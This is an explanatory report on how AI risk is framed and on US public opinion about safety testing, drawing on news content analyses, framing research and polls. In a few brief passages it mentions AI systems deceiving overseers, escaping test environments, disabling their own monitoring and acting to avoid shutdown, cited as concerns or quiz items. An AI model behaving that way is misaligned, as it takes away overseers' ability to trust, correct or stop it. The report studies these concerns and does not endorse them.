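# Framing AI as unreliable or as dangerously capable: effects on public support for safety policy

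## What does it mean to frame AI as unreliable or as dangerously capable?

Mandatory testing before release is a proposed rule that would bar companies from putting a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system into wide use until someone independent had checked it for dangers. The United States has no federal law of this kind, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal published on December 4, 2026, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Members of both parties in Congress want one. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, unveiled a bill that would make developers of the largest models submit them to a Department of Energy testing program before sale, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,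 has asked Congress for similar rules that would require independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

People who support the same rule for AI often give different reasons for it, and their reasons affect how they describe AI. Researchers use the term "framing" for presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which can change how people judge it. Most arguments for regulating AI use one or more of four framings.

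### Four arguments for the same test

An unreliability framing describes AI as a risk because it makes errors, invents facts, is biased or does not do what its sellers claim. Testing AI is then like inspecting a product. Someone who frames AI this way might cite a case that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had learned partly from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Critics of the AI industry's claims, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, tend to use this framing.

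A misuse framing describes AI as a risk because people can use it to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Under this framing, testers try to find out what a determined criminal could get from the system. Lawmakers and officials who work on national security often argue this way, as does the Future of Life Institute when it warns of cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

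A loss-of-control framing warns that capable AI systems may act against human wishes and resist correction. Its extreme form warns of human extinction. Testers would look for signs that a system deceives its overseers or tries to escape its test environment. AI safety organizations usually use this framing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the senators' bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because the bill would have the government evaluate whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. Some members of Congress now argue in similar terms. When three House members released the outline of another testing bill, the SAFE AI Act, in November 2026, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office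 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

An everyday-harm framing describes AI as a risk to jobs, children, relationships or privacy, whether or not the system works well. For example, a tester using this framing might check how a companion chatbot answers a lonely thirteen-year-old. Child-safety groups, family organizations and labor unions use the framing most regularly.

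Advocates mix these arguments. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, lists national security, public safety, civil liberties and healthy labor markets as grounds for a single testing program. In September 2026, twenty organizations asked Senate leaders for mandatory independent evaluation in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose usual concerns differ considerably. The letter's case rests mostly on catastrophe and loss of control, with one sentence on products that endanger users. An organization's usual concerns are therefore a poor predictor of the framing it will use in a given document.

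### How able is the AI in each argument?

Complaining that a chatbot invents court rulings implies that AI can do less than its sellers claim, while warning that AI will escape human control implies that it can do a great deal, or soon will. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, a system would need to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures to cause a severe loss of control. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

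How capable an AI system must be to enable misuse depends on the harm. Faking a video of a politician requires a much less capable system than helping to design a pathogen. Everyday harms vary as well. Job loss mostly depends on AI working, since an employer who replaces staff with a system that fails will have to hire again. A chatbot that leaks private conversations does harm however capable it is.

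A highly capable AI system can be biased, even though people usually list bias with errors and invented facts, as the definition of the unreliability framing does. Suppose a company trains a hiring system to predict whom its managers would have promoted, and those managers favored men. The more accurately the system predicts their choices, the more closely it repeats their prejudice. A message about bias therefore doesn't necessarily lower people's opinion of AI's abilities, and an experiment that uses bias as its only example of unreliability may miss any effect of calling AI incompetent.

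Unreliability and loss of control also overlap more than the public argument suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies both as malfunctions, because in both cases the system does something nobody intended. They differ in competence, since a chatbot that makes up a citation has failed at its task, while a system that disables its own monitoring has managed to do something its developers did not want.

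The journalist Casey Newton gave a well-known version of this contrast in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. Newton described one camp of critics who hold that AI "is fake and sucks" and another, closer to the laboratories, who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton worried that the first camp was failing to prepare because it took comfort in the idea that the technology would soon fade. Gary Marcus, whom Newton had singled out, replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this was a false dichotomy, because a system that is blind to facts can still produce propaganda, and one that makes things up could end up selecting targets for weapons.

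Marcus and Newton were partly arguing about different things. Marcus is right that a weak system can be dangerous. Newton's complaint is about what listeners conclude, and they may be reassured even though the argument gives them no reason to be. Only evidence about audiences can settle whether they are. Some positions fit neither framing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced, and they treat accidents, misuse and misaligned systems as separate problems, but they reject the picture of a superintelligence that people cannot control. People also disagree about priorities, and some critics say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes (the distraction hypothesis). There is also a political dispute over how capable AI is.

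### Two kinds of framing effect

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguished a frame in communication (the words and images a speaker uses) from a frame in thought (what a person considers relevant to an issue). A framing effect occurs when a speaker's frame in communication changes a listener's frame in thought. Researchers use "framing effect" for two different things.

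An equivalence effect comes from rewording the same facts. In the standard example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. The first program would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same two programs described by deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. An AI version would describe the same system as either "right in 95 cases out of 100" or "wrong in 5 cases out of 100".

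An emphasis effect comes from stressing different facts, not from rewording the same ones. In Druckman's example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Each description leads people to give more weight to considerations they already think relevant.

Emphasis can also change people's reasons for an opinion without changing the opinion itself. Druckman cites work by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders on white Americans' opposition to affirmative action. When the question described the policy as an undeserved advantage, opposition rested largely on racial attitudes. When it described the policy as reverse discrimination, people still opposed it, but because they saw a threat to their own group's interests.

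*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication research are emphasis frames. Nearly all experiments on AI risk use this kind of frame. A text about AI inventing facts and a text about AI escaping human control contain different information, so readers' answers may differ because of the emphasis, because they learned something new, or because one story is more frightening. Brugman reports that some scholars want to drop emphasis frames altogether for this reason, arguing that their effects are hard to distinguish from those of merely bringing a topic to mind.

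Brugman also argues for keeping emphasis experiments. Politicians and campaigners rarely just reword one fact, so these experiments come closer to real argument. Equivalence frames also convey more than the fact they reword. A speaker who says that two thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one third oppose it, hints at which side they are on. For AI policy, the practical question is which argument an advocate should make. Emphasis experiments can answer it, provided readers treat the result as the effect of the whole message and not of one part of it.

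### What a message can change

Studies of AI messages measure several outcomes, and headlines tend to merge them under "public opinion". Researchers use questions of roughly the following kind.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived capability | How able people believe AI is, now or soon | How likely is it that AI will outperform most experts within ten years? |
| Concern | How worried people are about AI or a particular harm | How worried are you that AI will cause serious harm? |
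| Policy support | Stated approval of a specific measure | Do you support requiring safety tests before release? |
| Salience | How highly people rank AI among other issues | Which of these issues matter most to your vote? |
| Action | What people do, or say they will do | Would you sign this petition? |

Suppose a woman who already favors mandatory testing reads that a chatbot invented court rulings. She now thinks AI is less capable. She worries more about lawyers who use chatbots and less about machines taking over, so whether her concern has risen or fallen depends on which harm the survey asks about. Her support for testing stays the same because it was already high, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. She still ranks housing costs above AI when she votes, and she does not write to her representative. A message about losing control of AI could instead leave her more impressed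 by AI and more frightened of it, yet doubtful that any government test would help.

The wording of a question determines what a survey measures. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, "that AI requires regulation", and separately measured how risky they thought AI was. The regulation question measures general support for rules, and someone can agree with it and still oppose a particular testing law.

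Small changes in wording matter too. Druckman reports that in the mid-1970s between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Question order can have as large an effect. In one survey, only 36% of Americans would admit Communist reporters to the United States, but 73% would when first asked whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Asking about AI disasters just before asking about regulation may therefore produce different answers from asking in the reverse order.

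### How to read a survey experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign each participant to read one of several texts. A control group usually reads nothing, or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so the researchers can attribute any difference beyond ordinary chance variation to the text.

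An experiment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in which more than 14,000 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The experiment can therefore show how these features affected people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who thought AI was risky with people who did not, but the researchers did not assign those beliefs, so the comparison cannot show that making people more worried would change the rules they prefer.

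Researchers often report the effect of a text as a coefficient. If a control group averages 3.6 on a worry scale from 1 to 5 and a group that read a warning averages 3.8, the coefficient is 0.2. The result would be the same if one reader in five had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.11 to 0.29. On a scale from 1 to 7, a coefficient of 0.2 would be a smaller share of the scale's range.

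To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of the readers − average of the control group) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation here is 1, the standardized effect is also 0.2, which is small by convention. If answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the readers would score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the text had no effect.

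A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the text had no effect. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If a message has no effect on any of twenty independent outcomes, the chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.02 in a study with five tests becomes 0.10 and no longer counts as significant. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) used this correction when comparing the emotions in different kinds of AI news. Other methods are less strict. A result that loses significance after correction may still be real, and a confidence interval gives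 a better idea of how large the effect could be.

To find out which of two framings works better, researchers have to test one directly against the other. Suppose a text about losing control of AI raises worry by 0.15 over the control group, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.26, and a text about AI's unreliability raises it by 0.10, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21. Only the first effect is significant, but the two differ by just 0.05, which is far too small a difference for a study of that size to show that the first text works better.

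In most experiments, participants also answer the questions within minutes of reading the text. According to a systematic review of longer studies that Bucchi and colleagues quote, the effects of news frames can outlast the first exposure, but how long they last depends heavily on whether people also encounter competing frames.

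## Which of these framings does the news use?

Most news about AI's harms concerns jobs, the economy and people who misuse the technology. Stories about losing control of AI made up about 7% of articles that mention any harm in the largest study to classify such articles. The share of coverage that describes AI as unreliable is less clear, because researchers have mostly grouped errors with other risks or recorded only whether a story was positive or negative.

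These findings come from content analyses, in which researchers collect texts and sort them by set rules. This method measures what Druckman calls frames in communication. It can show what readers were likely to see, but not how they interpreted it.

### Counts by type of risk

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) came close to counting the framings by sorting the AI harms reported in the news into categories. The researchers gathered English-language online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, found 12,385 articles from 105 news sites that reported at least one harm from AI. It summarized each harm in a sentence and assigned it to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that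 merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers checked the sorting by labeling 300 harms by hand. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.

Pooling the six countries gives the shares below. One article can fall into several categories, so they add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of articles | What it covers | Nearest framing |
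|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36% | Job losses, inequality, concentrated power, energy use | Mostly everyday harm |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, weapons | Misuse |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Bias, hateful or dangerous content | Partly unreliability |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19% | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, weak or opaque systems | Loss of control and unreliability together |
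| Misinformation | 19% | False information that AI produces by accident, loss of shared facts | Mostly unreliability |
| Privacy and security | 15% | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | Mostly everyday harm |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Overreliance on AI, loss of human agency | Mostly everyday harm |

American outlets supplied almost two thirds of the articles, so the pooled figures are weighted toward their coverage. These outlets wrote about economic and environmental harms more often than misuse (37% against 31%), while British outlets covered the two about equally.

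The percentages apply only to articles that reported a harm, which were about 40% of the 31,252 articles the researchers downloaded. Misuse therefore came up in about 13% of the whole collection. The researchers had found links to 178,172 articles, but most led to paywalls or missing pages. The business magazines *Forbes* and *Fortune* published 18% of the American articles in the collection, which may have raised the share about the economy.

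The category for system safety, failures and limitations is the hardest to use for comparing unreliability with loss of control. It includes both a chatbot that breaks down in an emergency and a system that deceives people to gain power, and Allaham and colleagues do not report the two separately. They say that within this category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT with "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. But they rely on selected examples, and the outlets rated furthest right published only about 6% of the American articles, so the articles on each topic would need to be counted to confirm the pattern.

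Bias also meant different things to different outlets. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of the harm articles from the outlets furthest right and 25% of those from the outlets furthest left. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were slanted against conservatives and that Google's Gemini depicted America's founders as people of color. Left-leaning outlets described police arresting a pregnant woman after facial recognition wrongly flagged her, and mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color. The facial recognition made an error, but the mortgage software may have accurately copied past prejudice, so a count of bias stories doesn't show how many readers learned that AI is incompetent.

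### A separate count of loss of control

In a companion study covering the same months, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted existential risks separately. They again used GPT-4o, this time on 16,312 articles that reported harms, from 157 news sites in 27 countries. Existential risks, which include threats to humanity, loss of control and AI whose aims conflict with human interests, appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Economic harms appeared in 25.3%, AI used to deceive or manipulate in 18.5%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%.

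The existential share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. In North America it was 6.7%. Outlets rated furthest right had a higher share than those rated furthest left (9.1% against 6.8%).

The 7.2% may be somewhat too high. In a check against hand-labeled harms, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential ones, but human coders had put a quarter of the harms it labeled existential in other categories. The published prompt also mistakenly defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied from the category above. GPT-4o probably relied on the category's name, since it still found nearly all the true cases.

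The main results show how often the news warned of catastrophe, but not how often it reported that AI gets things wrong. The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the hand-labeled cases. They dropped the category for invented or low-quality information, where it found 56%, and a broad category that included poor performance, where it found 49%.

The hand-labeled sample fills some of this gap. Two of the researchers independently sorted 1,060 harms, with almost perfect agreement, into categories that can be regrouped under the four framings:

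| Harms in the sample | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, political manipulation, crime, authoritarian use (misuse) | 163 | 15% |
| Economic harm (part of everyday harm) | 140 | 13% |
| Invented or poor information, poor performance (errors) | 74 | 7% |
| Existential threats (loss of control) | 38 | 4% |
| Discrimination and bias | 37 | 3% |

Errors came up about twice as often as loss of control, or three times as often if bias counts as unreliability. This is the only available count that separates the framings, and it is rough because some harms could go in more than one row and the table omits several categories, such as privacy and unsafe use in hospitals or courts.

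The sample also counts mentions, which are a poor guide to framing because framing is a matter of emphasis. GPT-4o reduced each article to a list of one-sentence harms before anyone labeled them. An article with a headline and twenty paragraphs about human extinction, plus one line about chatbots making things up, would add one existential harm and one error to the count, although almost every reader would remember it as a warning about extinction.

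Other recent studies divide the coverage differently. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with 57 AI professionals. It identifies three main debates, over how developers create AI, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow it down. The second debate is close to perceived capability but doesn't match types of risk. The paper also cites four narratives proposed by Fabrizio Gilardi and others: existential risk, faster development, immediate societal risks, and a balance of risks. These suit the distraction hypothesis, which sets catastrophe against present harms, but not a comparison with unreliability, because "immediate" risks can include a deepfake that works perfectly. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging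 Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) sorts British coverage by how it defines a technology, how new it makes the technology seem, how it describes the experience of using it, and how it evaluates it.

No large study through 2026 appears to count errors, bias, misuse and loss of control separately, article by article. The two closest studies also end in October 2024, so they miss later coverage of much more capable systems.

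### Why tone cannot fill the gap

Far more studies have measured tone, usually by sorting headlines or articles into positive, neutral and negative. Their results vary with the period, the outlets and the method. *The guarded engagement loop* (Syharat, Zaghi and Motaref, 2026), a theoretical paper, summarizes two of the largest. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage up to the mid-2010s and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs grew over time. Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared headlines from 12 countries and found that most were neutral, with more negative than positive. Outlets in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, framed AI negatively in about 24% of cases and put less emphasis on innovation than outlets elsewhere.

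British headlines gave a mixed picture of ChatGPT in its first months. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, read 671 headlines from January to May 2023 and drew their themes from the headlines rather than from a list prepared in advance. They called the portrayal "complex and at times paradoxical", since some headlines promised solutions to society's problems and others did the opposite. They found no strong split between left-leaning and right-leaning papers. Five months of headlines from one country are weak evidence about coverage today.

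Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Groningen examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found it more critical than complaints about media hype imply, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. By contrast, the commercial media monitor Carma rated 57% of the coverage positive in a study of 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Carma also found that chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive.

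Carma's 57% and the mostly neutral headlines in the 12-country study don't necessarily conflict. A headline has few words to express an attitude, so coders will label headlines neutral more often than full articles. Coders may also count a company's announcement of a new product as positive under one set of rules and neutral under another.

The Chilean study by Bucchi and colleagues measured emotions as well as topics. They collected 1,466 articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline from six national news sites. The archives begin between 2000 and 2014, depending on the site, and end in October 2024. The researchers split the articles at the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, and used a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together.

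In Chilean news coverage before ChatGPT, the three largest topics were AI's challenge to human identity and creativity, new laws to contain its risks, and the replacement of workers. Afterwards they were uncertainty about generative AI, faster medical research, and AI progress with no mention of risk. The uncertainty and medical topics accounted for 77% of the later articles. Bucchi and colleagues conclude that coverage moved from concern toward optimism.

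The researchers measured emotion by counting words from a list that links each word to feelings such as fear, trust or joy. Of the later three topics, the medical one scored highest on joy, but it also scored fairly high on anger and disgust. The researchers attributed the anger and disgust to the names of degenerative diseases, since the articles weren't criticizing AI. The list was also a machine translation from English that nobody had validated for Chilean Spanish.

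Even with better word lists, measuring tone would not show how capable a story makes AI seem. Stories about AI inventing court rulings and stories about AI escaping human control both count as negative, although they imply opposite things about AI's abilities. Positive stories can also make AI seem more capable. Chilean articles celebrating AI that takes years off drug development may have persuaded readers that AI is powerful without worrying them. The most negative Chilean topic included scientists doubting AI's earthquake predictions, which suggests unreliability, and bans on ChatGPT by Italy and Samsung over security. A rise in negative coverage could therefore come from any of the four framings.

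### From coverage to opinion

In the news counts, existential risk appears in about one in fourteen articles that report harms, though people who study AI have often assumed that frightening stories dominate. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, and most described a public conversation split between threats and miracle solutions. The interviewees had films, science fiction and company marketing in mind as well as news, and Chubb and colleagues note that they studied experts' beliefs, not the stories themselves. The counts and the experts' impressions could both be accurate if people remember a few dramatic stories or famous films longer than they remember the many reports about jobs.

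Content analyses can't settle which framing people see more often, because they count an article read by ten people the same as one read by ten million. They also leave out most of what people see on social media and television. It takes polls to learn whether the public thinks the coverage exaggerates, and experiments to learn how a headline affects its readers.

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of about 1,600 American adults in February 2024 and 1,700 in February 2025 about their media habits, and had them rate AI scientists on 13 items, each from 1 to 5. Respondents rated AI scientists worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general. AI scientists' lowest score was on unintended consequences, at 2.33 in 2025, compared with 2.85 for scientists in general.

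Walter and colleagues suspect a media influence, noting that the concern is consistent with the media's growing focus on AI's dangers. They did not test for one, and they call for research into whether the link is causal. Their figures give the idea limited support. Political ideology and media habits together explained about 17% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2024 and 7% in 2025, compared with 49% for climate scientists. In both years, people who more often used centrist news outlets and social media rated AI scientists slightly higher.

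A weak correlation doesn't rule out an influence. If nearly everyone hears the same warnings, heavy and light news users will differ little, even when the warnings have changed everyone's mind. "Unintended consequences" could also mean a false arrest, a lost job or a system that escapes its overseers, so the low score doesn't show which of these harms people had in mind.

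## What does the public already believe about AI's abilities and risks?

Most Americans already worry about AI and support safety rules, and most expect AI to become at least as capable as human experts. But far fewer think of AI unprompted, and voters rank it low among the issues they care about. Messages therefore have little room to increase support for safety rules, but much more room to increase how much people care about them.

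### Concern about catastrophe

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. A Turkish news report, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), gives the sample as 1,202 people, which implies a margin of error of at least three percentage points.

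Other polls that month found similar majorities. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure ten points below Quinnipiac's.

The 73% is the share of Americans concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, not the share who expect to lose control of it. Someone can be concerned about a possibility and still think it very unlikely. The question also didn't specify how AI would threaten survival, so a person who fears terrorists with an AI-designed virus could answer "very concerned". When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, although many may fear both.

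Some polls combine the two dangers in a single question. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance by developing weapons or "blackmailing users". According to its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Developing weapons suggests misuse, while blackmail could mean a criminal using a chatbot or a chatbot acting on its own, so advocates of either framing could cite the 63%.

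More people expect everyday harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026, for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked about the next ten years, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of online news and information. The accuracy question comes closest to the unreliability framing, but it also covers convincing fakes that people make on purpose.

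### Pace, control and regulation

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults polled said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

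In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds*, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly. The share answering "too quickly" is nearly the same in the AP-NORC poll, but Pew's three answers leave 16% of people unaccounted for, compared with about 1% in the AP-NORC poll. When a poll makes it easy to say "not sure", fewer people will say they are content with the pace, so only the "too quickly" figures are safe to compare.

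When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

People can think AI is moving too fast for any of the reasons behind the four framings. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as "extremely" or "very" important. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*.

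People who expect good things from AI often want regulation too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's earlier survey of 1,330 adults, from February 17 to March 20, 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. According to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative said the government had done too little, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This correlation doesn't show that frightening people would raise support for regulation.

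### How capable people think AI is

The Future of Life Institute published the most detailed of these surveys on perceived capability. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults for it between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, from running research projects to treating patients. They later read about "superhuman AI", which would far outdo the best humans at nearly all mental work.

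In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 75% of respondents thought companies would develop expert-level AI, while 15% expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The survey's descriptions may have raised the 75% and 67% figures, since respondents read the names of companies already working on such systems and read that many AI researchers expect a rapid step from expert-level to superhuman AI.

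The same people knew less about what AI could already do. In Bryson Gillette's 16-item quiz on current abilities, many knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, but just under half knew that it can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Warnings about losing control of AI depend partly on these last two abilities, so a message about them would tell many readers something new.

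People who did better on the quiz were more worried about superhuman AI. Among the 24% with high scores, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to build it, compared with 48% among the 15% with low scores. Part of the gap may come from low scorers having weaker opinions about everything, since they also saw less merit in some of the benefits. But low scorers were 16 to 31 points below high scorers on the risks and at most 17 points below them on the benefits.

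High scorers were also older and more often college graduates, and either difference could explain some of the gap in worry. The gap therefore doesn't establish that teaching people about AI's abilities makes them more worried. People who described themselves as advanced or expert users, by contrast, were more likely than low scorers to support unrestricted development (46% versus 39%).

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 adults to think about everything they had heard or read about AI. Of these, 21% said AI had been made a bigger deal than it really is, 36% said a smaller deal, 36% said people had described it about right, and 5% had heard nothing about AI. The question covered conversations and advertisements as well as news, so the 21% were not judging journalists alone. Someone can also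 think AI is very capable and still find the excitement excessive, so the answers don't reflect only views of AI's abilities.

In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 76% nevertheless said they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about it, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). At least 56% must therefore have held both views. The totals don't show whether the people who trust AI least are more or less worried than everyone else, a comparison that would more directly test Newton's complaint that skepticism is comforting.

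### What people say without a prompt

All of these questions mentioned AI. The Existential Risk Observatory tried to avoid that by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted anyone who named AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. In its latest American survey, 24% did, according to Otto's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The 24% and Quinnipiac's 73% can both be right because they measure different things. The first survey's open question shows which dangers come to mind first, while Quinnipiac's direct question shows how people react when asked about one. Someone who listed nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic would count as unaware of AI risk in the first survey, but could still truthfully say he was somewhat concerned when asked directly about AI.

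Otto calls the method rough and reports that some participants gave careless or contradictory answers. Each survey had only 300 participants, all from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Sampling error alone gives the 24% figure a range of about 19% to 29%, and Prolific users may have heard more about AI than other Americans.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked an open question about which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI. In response, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Stories about chatbots making things up therefore concern the AI that many people already picture. Warnings about systems that escape human oversight require people to picture something else, or to connect the warning with films they have seen.

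When Pew asked people to describe AI's risks in their own words, they talked more about lost human abilities and weaker relationships than about catastrophe. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that one teacher feared children would no longer develop their own curiosity and problem-solving skills. She also said that a notable share of the answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she thought films had prepared people to fear AI in a way that no film had done for smartphones.

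AI's salience to voters is even lower. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry campaigned against him, launched an organization in September 2026 that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about. Bores had reason to want a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. The ranking also suggests that a politician who ignores the 64% in the AP-NORC poll may lose few votes.

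### Trends in repeated questions

Pew Research Center has regularly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed near that level since, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. Pew often measures the rise from 37% in 2021, but it worded the question differently that year, so that figure is not directly comparable. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has kept climbing among adults under 30.

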